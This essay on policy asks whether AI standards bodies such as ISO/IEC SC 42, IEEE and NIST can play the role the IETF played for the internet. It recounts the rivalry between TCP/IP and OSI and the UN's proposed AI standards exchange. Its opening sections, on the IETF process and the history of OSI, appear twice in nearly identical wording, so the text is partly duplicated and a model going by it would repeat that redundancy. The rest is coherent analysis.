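# Whether AI standards bodies can play the role the IETF played for the internet

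## How the IETF sets internet standards and who writes AI standards

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do something, such as cut a screw thread, pass data between two computers or keep track of the risks in a business. Standards bodies write and publish these agreements, which are mostly voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986, sets many of the internet's protocols, the rules by which computers address, route and encrypt the data they exchange. In an introduction to its work, the IETF disclaims any power to "control, or even patrol" the internet, but equipment makers, software firms and network operators around the world implement its documents.

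The main bodies now writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the engineers' association IEEE, and national institutes such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People who doubt that legislatures can keep up with AI often look to these bodies, citing the internet as a precedent. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary standards are the most promising of the imperfect options for governing AI, drawing on the record of standards in earlier digital technologies. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed an "AI standards exchange" to bring the scattered efforts together. How well the internet precedent applies to AI depends on how the IETF gets its standards written and used.

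### From draft to internet standard

The IETF has no members. Anyone can take part by joining a mailing list, and more than 7,000 people actively participate each year. They take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time, so a router manufacturer may send dozens of engineers but has no seat or vote. The only fee is for registering for one of the three week-long meetings each year.

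A standard begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may write and post. If enough people care about it, a working group adopts it and revises it on a public mailing list, where the group conducts all its official business. Posting a draft gives it no official status. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), which set the rules from that year, warned vendors never to claim compliance with a draft. Under those rules, a draft left unrevised for six months was removed from the directory.

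IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus and running code", a phrase from a 1992 talk in which the internet architect David Clark also rejected "kings, presidents and voting". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of rough consensus. A chair should ask who cannot live with format A, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it, because asking about preferences draws objections to every format. The group then has to address each reason, either by changing the design or by explaining why the problem is not serious enough to stop the work. For example, if an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y, the group may agree but still choose X because its members have already written a good deal of similar code and do not trust an untested alternative. The engineer remains unhappy and can appeal, but the chair can declare rough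 consensus because the group has answered his objection.

Under this rule, the number of people on each side does not decide the outcome. Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against might fall short of rough consensus if the five have a technical objection that nobody has answered, and that five in favour and a hundred against might reach it. He also rules out horse-trading, where two camps drop their objections to each other's proposals and put both into the standard, because that leaves two problems unsolved instead of one. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum so that they can get a sense of the room without counting heads. Resnick wrote partly to complain that by 2014 much IETF decision-making had become hard to tell from voting, and that minority concerns often went unheard. His account is therefore better evidence of what the IETF aims for than of what happens in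 every group.

A working group sends its finished draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the IETF's technical leadership. The IESG announces a "Last Call" of at least two weeks, during which anyone may comment, and then decides whether to approve the document. Approved documents appear in the Request for Comments (RFC) series, which has kept its name since 1969, and anyone can download them for free.

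The second half of the slogan, running code, applies less strictly at this point. A new specification enters the series as a "Proposed Standard", which usually requires no working implementation, though having one helps a great deal. Only promotion to full "Internet Standard" requires proof in use. At least two independent implementations must work together and be widely deployed, and the specification must have no unused features that add much complexity. Very few documents get that far. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011), which set out the current test, also cut the number of levels from three to two because the vast majority of specifications never left the lowest one.

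The internet runs largely on Proposed Standards, and the official wording now reflects this. Bradner's 1996 rules, *The Internet Standards Process*, called them immature and advised against using them where disruption would matter. A draft replacement with the same title, by Salz and Bradner (2026), describes them as good enough to deploy on the internet. In practice, the decisive test comes after publication, when engineers elsewhere try to implement the standard and connect their work to what others have built. A standard that doesn't work, or that nobody wants, goes unused without anyone having to repeal it.

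### How TCP/IP beat OSI

TCP and IP, the internet's core protocols, once had a rival with far stronger institutional backing, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The historian Andrew Russell describes the origins of both in *OSI*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. In 1975 an international group of network researchers submitted a joint design to the CCITT, the standards committee of the telephone monopolies, which rejected it as risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where they directed the development of TCP/IP among a small circle of contractors. Many of those who stayed behind joined a new ISO committee, set up after a British proposal of 1977, to design the complete set of network standards called OSI.

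OSI soon had nearly everyone's support. Computer companies and the European Economic Community invested in it. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), governments of almost every country opposed the internet protocols, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Even the US government, which was paying for TCP/IP, formally switched its support to OSI. NIST records that OSI protocols became mandatory in federal contracts for network products on 15 August 1990.

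The OSI work went slowly. Each standard had to pass through four formal stages, and any interested party could take part. IBM's delegates skillfully steered the discussion to protect the company's own network products. When computer scientists and telephone engineers could not agree on how packets of data should travel, the committee put both designs into the standard, the kind of horse-trading Resnick later warned against. Delegates complained about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". In 1989 Brian Carpenter, himself an OSI advocate, gave a talk asking whether OSI was too late, and the audience stood to applaud. By the mid-1990s the project was over. In May 1995 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement that agencies specify OSI protocols and let them buy products built to other open,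 voluntary standards, such as the IETF's.

OSI was more open than TCP/IP in the sense that mattered at the time, because every interest could take part, and Russell (2014) counts this as its fatal flaw in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*. TCP/IP came from a small group with a single patron. That patron subsidised researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, and on 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old ARPANET protocol, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. The IETF was formed three years later and extended a network that already worked. This history fits badly with the IETF's own folklore, which treats TCP/IP's success as a win for open, voluntary engineering over government committees. Clark's 1992 slides, which Russell reproduces, called OSI yesterday's "standards elephant".

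Price and timing also mattered. Anyone could implement the internet protocols for free, while a manufacturer who wanted the OSI standards had to buy paper copies from ISO one at a time. In a message to an internet-history mailing list, the network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) said Russell's article was accurate but focused too much on committees. He called TCP/IP's head start in users "really a Big Deal", because people join a communication network to reach the others already on it. The US mandate could not undo that head start. According to a passage circulated on the same list in the thread *GOSIP & compliance* (2022), administrators kept running TCP/IP, pointing out that the mandate covered only what they bought. Of these causes, TCP/IP's installed base seems to me the hardest for any committee to have overcome, even a well-run one.

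## How the IETF sets internet standards and who writes AI standards

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do something, such as cut a screw thread, pass data between two computers or keep track of the risks in a business. Standards bodies write and publish these agreements, which are mostly voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986, develops many of the internet's protocols, the rules by which computers address, route and encrypt the data they exchange. The IETF says in an introduction to its work that it has no power to "control, or even patrol" the internet, but equipment makers, software firms and network operators around the world implement its documents.

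The main bodies now writing standards for artificial intelligence are a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the engineers' association IEEE, and national institutes such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People who doubt that legislatures can keep up with AI often look to these bodies, citing the internet as a precedent. Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that voluntary standards are the most promising of the imperfect options for governing AI, drawing on the record of standards in earlier digital technologies. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed an "AI standards exchange" to bring the scattered efforts together. How far the internet precedent applies to AI depends on how the IETF gets its standards written and used, a process that is more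 unusual than its reputation for openness suggests.

### From draft to internet standard

The IETF has no members. Anyone can take part by joining a mailing list, and more than 7,000 people are active participants in a given year. They take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time, so a router manufacturer may send dozens of engineers but has no seat or vote. The only fee is for registering for the week-long meetings, which are held three times a year.

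A standard begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may write and post. If enough people care about it, a working group adopts it and revises it on a public mailing list, where the group conducts all its official business. Posting a draft gives it no official standing. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), which has governed the process since its publication, warned vendors never to claim compliance with a draft, and a draft left unrevised for six months was removed from the directory.

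Working groups decide by "rough consensus and running code", a phrase from a 1992 talk in which the internet architect David Clark also rejected "kings, presidents and voting". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of rough consensus. A chair should ask who cannot live with format A, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, since the latter question will draw objections and asking it about format B may draw more. The group must then address each reason by changing the design or explaining why the problem is not serious enough to stop the work. For example, if an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y, the group might agree but still choose X because its members have already written a lot of similar code and do not trust an untested alternative. The chair can then declare rough consensus because the group has answered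 the objection, although the engineer remains unhappy and can appeal.

Rough consensus is not decided by counting votes. Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against might fall short of it, if the five have a technical objection that nobody has met, and that five in favour and a hundred against might reach it. He also rules out horse-trading, where two camps drop their objections to each other's proposals and put both into the standard, because that leaves two unsolved problems instead of one. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, to get a sense of the room without counting heads. Resnick wrote partly to complain that, by 2014, more and more IETF decisions had become hard to tell from votes, and majorities quite often won without considering minority concerns. His account is better evidence of what the IETF aims for than of what happens in every group.

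A working group sends its finished draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the IETF's technical leadership. The IESG announces a "Last Call" of at least two weeks, during which anyone may comment, and then decides whether to approve the document. Approved documents appear in the Request for Comments (RFC) series, which has kept its name since 1969, and anyone can download them for free.

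The second half of the slogan, running code, is not a strict requirement at first. A new specification enters the standards track as a "Proposed Standard", which usually requires no working implementation, though having one helps a great deal. Only promotion to full "Internet Standard" requires proof in use. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) requires at least two independent implementations that work together and are widely deployed, and a specification with no unused features that add much complexity. Very few specifications get that far. The 2011 document reduced the number of levels from three to two after a decade in which the vast majority of specifications never left the lowest level.

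Much of the internet runs on Proposed Standards, and the official wording has changed to reflect this. Bradner (1996) called them immature and advised against using them where disruption would matter. Salz and Bradner's (2026) draft replacement for those rules describes them as good enough to deploy on the internet. In practice, the decisive test comes after publication, when engineers elsewhere try to implement the standard and connect their work to other implementations. A standard that doesn't work, or that nobody wants, goes unused without anyone having to repeal it.

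### How TCP/IP beat OSI

The internet's core protocols, TCP and IP, once competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of network standards with far more influential backers. The historian Andrew Russell describes this rivalry in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*. In 1975 an international group of network researchers submitted a joint design to the CCITT, the international committee for telecommunication standards, but telephone engineers there rejected it as risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where they directed a small circle of contractors in developing TCP/IP. Many of the group's remaining members joined a new ISO committee, which grew out of a 1977 British proposal, to design OSI as a complete set of network standards.

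OSI soon had nearly everyone's support, including investment from computer companies and the European Economic Community. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), governments of almost every country actively opposed the internet protocols, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Even the US government, which was paying for TCP/IP, officially backed OSI. NIST records that OSI protocols became mandatory in federal contracts for network products on 15 August 1990.

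The work went slowly. Each OSI standard had to pass through four formal stages, and any interested party could take part. IBM's delegates skilfully steered the discussion to suit the company's business. When computer scientists and telephone engineers could not agree on how packets of data should travel, they put both designs into the standard, the kind of horse-trading that Resnick would later warn against. Delegates quarrelled over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". In 1989 Brian Carpenter, himself an OSI advocate, gave a talk asking whether OSI was too late, and received a standing ovation. By the mid-1990s the project was over. In May 1995 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement that agencies specify OSI protocols and let them buy products built to other open, voluntary standards,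 such as the IETF's.

In the history told in Russell's *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014), TCP/IP came from a small group with a single patron. That patron subsidised researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old ARPANET protocol, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. The IETF did not yet exist, and it later inherited a working network and extended it. OSI was open in the sense that every interest could take part, which Russell counts as its fatal flaw. This history does not fit well with IETF folklore, in which TCP/IP's success was a win for open, voluntary engineering over government committees. Clark's 1992 slides, which Russell reproduces, called OSI yesterday's "standards elephant", and at the same meeting hundreds of engineers revolted against leaders who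 had suggested borrowing a protocol from OSI.

Price and timing also mattered. Anyone could implement the internet protocols for free, while a manufacturer who wanted the OSI standards had to buy paper copies from ISO one at a time. In a message to an internet-history mailing list, the network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) called Russell's article accurate but too focused on the standards process. In his view, TCP/IP's head start in users was "really a Big Deal", because people join a communication network to reach the others already on it. The US mandate could not undo that advantage. A passage that circulated on the same list, in the thread *GOSIP & compliance* (2022), describes administrators who kept running TCP/IP and pointed out that the rule covered only what they bought. Of all these causes, the installed base was probably the hardest for even a well-run committee to overcome.

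ISO, whose OSI protocols lost to TCP/IP, is one of the two parent organizations of today's main international committee on AI standards. Like the OSI effort, the committee works through national delegations, moves drafts through formal stages, and sells its documents. These similarities are weaker evidence than they might seem that the committee's standards will also fail. ISO has published many standards that firms use, and most AI standards address a different kind of problem from the one OSI and TCP/IP both addressed.

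### Standards that connect and standards that protect

In 2001, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal sorted standards into four categories by the problem each one solves, as summarised in Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* Technological interconnectivity standards, such as a common railway gauge, make equipment work together. Transactional interconnectivity standards, such as model contracts, make it easier for organisations to deal with one another. Standards for physical externalities limit the harm that one party's conduct does to others, with pollution the usual example. Standards for policy externalities address problems that one country's rules cause for people and firms in another.

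An *interoperability standard* lets different products or networks work together, so each adopter gains directly. For example, a computer that adopts TCP can connect to every other computer that uses it, and can't reach them otherwise. Nobody needs to check that the owner has complied, because a faulty implementation makes connections fail.

An *externality standard* is meant to reduce harm to others, so the adopter bears the burden while much of the benefit goes elsewhere. One example is a bias test for software that uses a language model to rank job applications. The vendor might run the same CVs under male and female names, compare the scores, and retrain or adjust the model if they differ. This takes engineering time and may reduce accuracy. Applicants gain the most, but they are not the vendor's customers and may never learn that the test took place. If the vendor skips the test, the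 product works just as well on the employer's computers. The criteria for passing are also open to dispute, because people disagree about which outcomes are fair and discrimination law varies by country.

Some standards do both jobs. TLS, the IETF protocol that encrypts web traffic, protects users from eavesdroppers, and a browser and a website must both support it to communicate securely. AI standards mostly address externalities. Roberts and Ziosi find comparatively little demand for interconnectivity standards in AI, since one company's model seldom has to work with another's, and they list only a few, such as standards for moving data between cloud services. Much more effort has gone into making AI safer or fairer and into helping firms satisfy several countries' rules at once. They add that companies need little encouragement to adopt interconnectivity standards, but typically adopt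 standards against physical externalities only under pressure from regulators or customers, or out of concern for their reputation.

### Who writes the AI standards

In 2017, ISO and IEC created a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, within JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. By a 2025 count, its members were 45 participating countries, which vote, and 25 observing countries, which may follow the work and comment. Each country acts through its national standards body, which appoints experts to the drafting groups and usually forms its position in a domestic committee of companies, academics, officials and sometimes consumer groups. An engineer at an AI company who wants to change a sentence in a draft standard therefore goes through her national body or one of the outside organisations that SC 42 admits as non-voting liaisons.

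Like the IETF, SC 42 works by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition, not necessarily unanimity. SC 42 also votes, which the IETF does not. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. Outsiders can also see much less of SC 42's work than of the IETF's, which publishes its mailing lists, attendance lists and minutes. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts partly because many institutions publish so little about who proposed or drafted a standard.

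Three SC 42 publications come up often. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines terms. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a *management standard*, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, such as assigning responsibility and assessing impacts, but does not set how well any model must perform. An auditor can certify a company against it. Narrower documents include ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), which describes sources of unwanted bias, statistical measures of it and ways of treating it, but does not focus specifically on language models. ISO still sells most of its standards by the copy, at prices that can reach a couple of hundred Swiss francs.

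IEEE works more like the IETF at the drafting stage, because people can join many of its working groups as individuals. In other groups the participants are companies and institutions, with one vote each. Approval requires a formal ballot in which at least 75 per cent of the balloting group must respond and at least 75 per cent of those voting yes or no must vote yes. Balloters must belong to IEEE's standards association or pay a fee. IEEE's 7000 series, much of which is free, deals with the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for identifying the values of people affected by a product and turning them into design requirements. IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check, and IEEE 7003 (2024) offers methods for dealing with algorithmic bias.

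The national institutes differ more than their shared label suggests. NIST is the US government agency that once told federal buyers to specify OSI. It has no vote in SC 42, where the private American National Standards Institute represents the United States. Its AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) is free and voluntary, and organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST held workshops and took public comments on drafts, but its own staff settled the text. No outside group had to reach consensus on it, so the framework is official guidance rather than a standard, though it resembles one. A companion document of July 2024 applies the framework to generative AI.

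The British Standards Institution is a private body under royal charter. It casts the United Kingdom's vote in SC 42, sells British standards, including one from 2023 on validating AI for healthcare, and helps run the AI Standards Hub, a free online guide to the field. The Standardization Administration of China, a state agency, casts China's vote. Chinese national standards are either recommended or compulsory. In 2025 the authorities issued a recommended standard on the security of generative AI services and a compulsory one on labelling AI-generated content. Firms operating in China must follow the labelling standard, whereas router makers can choose whether to follow an RFC.

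| | Who takes part | Who decides | Cost of reading | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Working group by rough consensus, then the IESG | Free | RFCs, such as those for TCP, IP and TLS |
| SC 42 | Experts whom national bodies appoint, plus liaisons | Participating countries, one vote each | Mostly paid | ISO/IEC 22989, 23894, 42001 |
| IEEE | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | Balloting group, 75 per cent approval | Much of the 7000 series free | IEEE 7000, 7001, 7003 |
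| NIST | Anyone may comment on drafts | NIST | Free | AI Risk Management Framework |

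## The case for open standards and the UN's proposed AI standards exchange

TCP/IP spread because adopting it let networks connect to one another. Few of the AI standards published so far connect one product to another, so the case for relying on them needs a different basis. Mueller and Yoo argue for them by comparison with the alternatives. An ideal regime for AI would answer to voters, draw on deep expertise, change quickly and cost little to enforce. These qualities conflict, since public consultation makes a rule more accountable but also slower. Mueller and Yoo therefore call private consensus standards a "second-best" and compare them with the regulation legislatures actually produce, such as the EU's AI Act and recent laws in Colorado and Utah. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because the AI Act itself relies on standards bodies for technical detail. Mueller and Yoo would still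 have government punish firms that falsely claim to follow a standard and stop companies from rigging the process against rivals.

### Four advantages over regulation

Mueller and Yoo first argue that users can choose among rival standards. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. A regulator who had picked Bluetooth early would have bound everyone to the mistake. Standards bodies compete too. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, tired of "endless philosophical rat holes" at the IETF and set up the World Wide Web Consortium with other browser developers. But both examples concern interoperability standards, where users soon notice which design works, whereas a job applicant can't tell which of two bias tests a recruiter's software has passed. Mueller and Yoo accept that firms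 will judge a standard by their own criteria, which may not match the public's.

A regulator could avoid picking a design by setting a target and letting each firm decide how to meet it, as with limits on air pollution. Mueller and Yoo reply that the risks of AI seldom reduce to a simple number. That is a fair objection to regulation, but it also applies to safety standards, because a committee writing one needs something to measure too.

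Mueller and Yoo also argue that open bodies can draw on the people who build AI systems, who are the first to see how those systems fail. Governments struggle to hire these people when salaries for new PhDs can reach $800,000. Open bodies can also admit civil society groups, whose views matter on contested questions such as what counts as bias. Large companies could dominate because they can pay specialists to follow every draft, but Mueller and Yoo answer that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things and will check one another. They also suggest that a body could require consensus within each group of participants, which neither SC 42 nor the IETF does. Under the usual definition of consensus, a body could in theory approve a standard that most civil society participants oppose, if those participants make up only 15 per cent of the room.

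On speed, Mueller and Yoo point out that EU officials spent more than a year drafting a law for single-purpose AI systems, then had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. The final law presumes "systemic risk" in any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mueller and Yoo doubt that such thresholds can last, since the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computation. These cases are better evidence that regulation is slow than that standards are fast. The International Chamber of Commerce, which speaks for business, accepts in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that standards bodies need time to consult many parties and bring them to agreement. SC 42's 2024 document on bias still did not focus on language models. Mueller and Yoo also warn against setting standards too early, as the designers of OSI did, but they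 acknowledge that the public may be exposed to harm while engineers wait for proven methods.

Their last argument is that standards can reach further than laws. A law usually applies only within one country, while a firm anywhere can adopt a standard. They concede that AI needs global agreement less than the internet does, because a system built to one country's rules still works if its neighbour's rules differ. The main benefit of a shared standard is that a company can sell one product in many markets. They add that a treaty harmonising national laws would arguably do this better, but that governments have repeatedly failed to agree even on privacy and data flows.

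These arguments support open standards bodies in general more than they support the existing ones. Mueller and Yoo criticise ISO and IEC for relying on national delegations and for charging for their standards. The institution they have in mind seems closer to the IETF than to SC 42.

### Why a firm might adopt a standard that costs it money

Mueller and Yoo expect firms to adopt externality standards too, partly from fear that legislators may impose stricter rules if voluntary efforts look inadequate. This incentive works only while the threat of regulation is believable. The threat is plausible in the United States, where bills on frontier AI are pending, but much weaker internationally. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

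Liability gives firms another reason to comply with standards. An employer who screens applicants with software must still obey discrimination law, and a developer whose carelessness injures someone may have to pay damages. A court may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. This incentive is probably strongest when a particular person can show an injury, and weaker when the harm is spread thinly across many people.

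Mueller and Yoo's most speculative answer is reputation. They expect a public backlash, which could lead to regulation, if companies abandon a strict, broadly representative body and write a looser standard elsewhere. That requires the public to notice the difference between two technical documents. In each of these answers, the pressure to adopt comes from legislatures, courts or customers, none of which the standards body controls.

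### Cihon's earlier case for the existing bodies

Cihon, writing at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, had already argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that some standards need outside pressure. He distinguished "network standards", which firms follow because they gain from coordinating, from "enforced standards", which correspond roughly to externality standards. An enforced standard creates a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm does better by ignoring the standard, whatever the others do, unless an institution rewards compliance or punishes noncompliance.

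His best precedent is ISO 14001, a management standard for reducing an organisation's effect on the environment. Certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet by 2017 the standard had spread to 171 countries, with more than 360,000 certifications. Firms paid in part because a certificate improved their standing with environmental regulators.

Cihon lists several ways a voluntary standard can acquire this kind of force. World Trade Organization rules require member states to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Governments and multinational companies can require their suppliers to comply. A company that must comply in one large market may find it cheaper to comply everywhere, and then lobby other countries to hold its competitors to the same standard. For example, the chemical company DuPont pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting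 chemicals after the US regulated them. Cihon thought SC 42 was a better venue than IEEE for long-term work, largely because governments already write ISO standards into their regulations.

Cihon acknowledged the limits of standards. ISO 14001 spread better practices among middling firms without solving the larger environmental problems, and a count of certificates measures adoption rather than pollution. The trade rules cover products and closely related processes, not basic research, and few disputes under them have ended successfully. The incentives to follow a standard also weaken the further the work is from a sale. A hospital can insist on certified software, but no customer can set requirements for a laboratory training a model it may never release. Cihon therefore thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community, and he knew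 of no precedent for one. This is a serious gap for AI safety because some of the largest risks may arise before anyone buys the product.

### Global reach and national rivalry

Cihon saw state involvement as mostly an advantage, because governments can enforce the standards a committee writes. Mueller and Yoo worry more about it. They cite a Wall Street Journal report on a leadership election at 3GPP, the group that sets mobile-phone standards, in which a candidate from the Chinese company Huawei ran. Representatives of other Chinese firms reportedly had to record proof that they had voted for the preferred candidate. Mueller and Yoo call the evidence of such conduct limited, and suggest that standards bodies give governments an advisory role but no say in decisions.

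China's activity in AI standards has since become a test of the claim that standards cross borders easily. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, its market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 are general, covering subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total appears to include unfinished work. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a Chinese-language report of the press conference, describes a smart-city standard that had only been approved as a project. Other Chinese-led standards, such as ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2024) on data quality, are complete.

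A country that leads a standard usually chooses the subject and supplies the person who edits the draft. Its experts set the starting text, which matters a lot in a document full of small technical choices, and they can base it on methods their own companies already use. China also holds the secretariat of a new ISO committee on logistics, which gives it some influence over that committee's agenda and timetable. But the leading country gets no extra vote in SC 42, and delegations that dislike the draft can amend it or vote it down.

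The leader also cannot make anyone use the resulting standard. A Chinese official quoted by 付 said that EU institutions had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. If so, Chinese experts have influenced how Europeans check AI systems, but serving as a reference does not in itself make the standard legally binding.

The announcement gives Mueller and Yoo some support, because it shows that China still puts effort into shared bodies and has not retreated to purely national standards. But in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, described a more fragmented world in which "it's much more difficult to reach consensus."

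### The UN advisory body's proposal

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB), formed in October 2023, saw disorder where Mueller and Yoo see useful competition among standards. According to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the number of AI standards from ISO and IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by June 2024. The HLAB complained that words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions, and that computer scientists and social scientists often understood them differently. It also found few agreed standards covering AI's energy use. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, told the HLAB that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

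Both views can be right, about different standards. Competition between interoperability standards tends to end by itself, as it did between TCP/IP and OSI. Companies face no similar pressure to agree on one definition of fairness, so several can coexist, and a firm can pick whichever is easiest to meet.

The HLAB's Recommendation 3 was an AI standards exchange. It would bring together people from national and international standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and a new international scientific panel. They would have three tasks:

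- keep a register of definitions, and of the standards that apply to measuring and evaluating AI systems;
- debate and evaluate the standards, and the processes that produce them;
- identify gaps where new standards are needed.

The HLAB proposed a "clearing house" that would build on existing efforts such as the AI Standards Hub, rather than have the UN write more standards. A new UN office for AI would support it. ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE could lead an annual summit, and UN agencies for human rights, labour and intellectual property would take part. For now, the UN would only provide a forum. If safety standards became more formal, a future international agency could use them as a basis for monitoring and verification. This would go well beyond the IETF's role, since the IETF does not check whether anyone complies with its standards.

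### From New Delhi to Seoul and after

UN member states took up part of the idea in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024, the month of the HLAB's final report. The Compact calls on standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. ISO, IEC and ITU responded in October 2024 by holding the first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi and announcing another in Seoul, which ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) describes as a joint effort to promote safety, transparency and inclusivity in AI. ITU is the UN's agency for digital technologies and the parent of the CCITT, the committee that turned down the early internet design. Its *AI Standards for Global Impact* records that the three organisations also proposed in October to set up an AI Standards Exchange Database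 by 2025.

ITU launched the database on 11 July 2025, during its AI for Good summit. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), it contains over 700 standards and technical reports. IEEE, the AI Standards Hub and the IETF were partners. Hersey's *UN adds to global AI governance push with centralized standards database* (2025) reported that the contributors called the database only part of a solution for global AI governance.

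The name has caused some confusion. ITU used "International AI Standards Exchange" for a day of talks at the same summit, and IEEE (2025) used it for the database, which it called a "centralized repository". Neither is the standing forum the HLAB had described.

The Seoul summit of December 2025 drew more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments that ISO, IEC and ITU made there: to consider AI's social as well as technical side, to deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights, to strengthen a community open to many kinds of participants, and to cooperate with companies on training and skills. None of the commitments includes a specific standard to write, a procedure to change or a date.

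By 2026 the database had grown to more than 870 standards and related publications, some still in development, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. ITU's *AI for Good 2026* adds the European body ETSI and the standards organisation TTA to the list of sources. The total isn't directly comparable with the 117 standards the HLAB counted, because the database covers more organisations and includes technical reports and drafts. Other parts of the HLAB's plan took shape that summer. The UN's 40-member scientific panel warned that policymakers might get the evidence they need too late to act on it, and governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

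### What the exchange does so far

Of the HLAB's three tasks, the register is the nearest to completion. The database sorts its entries by industry, by use and by the human activity that an AI system automates. A hospital buying diagnostic software can find relevant work from several organisations in one place, and a committee can check whether another has already covered its subject. The database improves on the AI Standards Hub's earlier catalogue, which the Hub described as holding nearly 300 standards. But the HLAB also asked for a register of definitions, and ITU's three components are a catalogue, a news service and training courses. If the catalogue lists two standards that define transparency differently, a buyer still won't know which definition to use.

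Debate has taken place, mostly at events. The launch panel in July 2025 was scheduled for forty minutes and had speakers from the UN, ISO, IEC, IEEE, ITU and the British government. Evaluation is harder because it would mean telling an organisation that its standard is weak or that its procedures shut people out. ISO, IEC and ITU run these meetings and have little reason to invite such criticism. An independent chair, or the scientific panel that the HLAB wanted involved, would be better placed to make it.

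The search for gaps has produced more concrete results. ITU used the workshops of July 2025 to identify priorities for new or continuing work in areas such as cybersecurity, healthcare, energy efficiency and the detection of faked media. In July 2026 the AI for Good summit announced a focus group on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. ITU says the group will develop frameworks for agents' digital identity and for keeping their behaviour trustworthy and accountable. This work is closer to AI safety than most of the 2025 priorities. But it is ITU's own programme, and identifying a gap does not oblige SC 42, IEEE or any other body to fill it.

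The IETF both catalogues standards, in its RFC series, and writes them, in its working groups. The database only catalogues them. Suppose a developer wants a common test of whether an AI agent stays within the permissions its user has granted. If no such test exists, the database can at best show this gap. The database has no working group to draft the test, no chair to decide whether the group has answered an objection, and no procedure for approving the result. The developer would have to persuade her national body to raise the matter in SC 42, or start a project at IEEE. If two incompatible tests already exist, the database can list both but cannot choose between them or combine them. Even the full exchange the HLAB designed would have left the drafting to the existing bodies, under their present rules on who may take part and vote.

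## The case that standards bodies cannot carry AI safety

Mueller and Yoo rely mostly on what voluntary standards did for earlier technologies, while Roberts and Ziosi used 50 interviews to ask how well the work on AI standards is going. The interviews covered set topics but allowed follow-up questions. To get a range of views, they chose people from ISO and similar bodies, competing groups such as business consortia, and governments and companies that adopt standards. Their test case was fairness in large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Fairness was already a relatively mature area of AI policy before LLMs complicated it.

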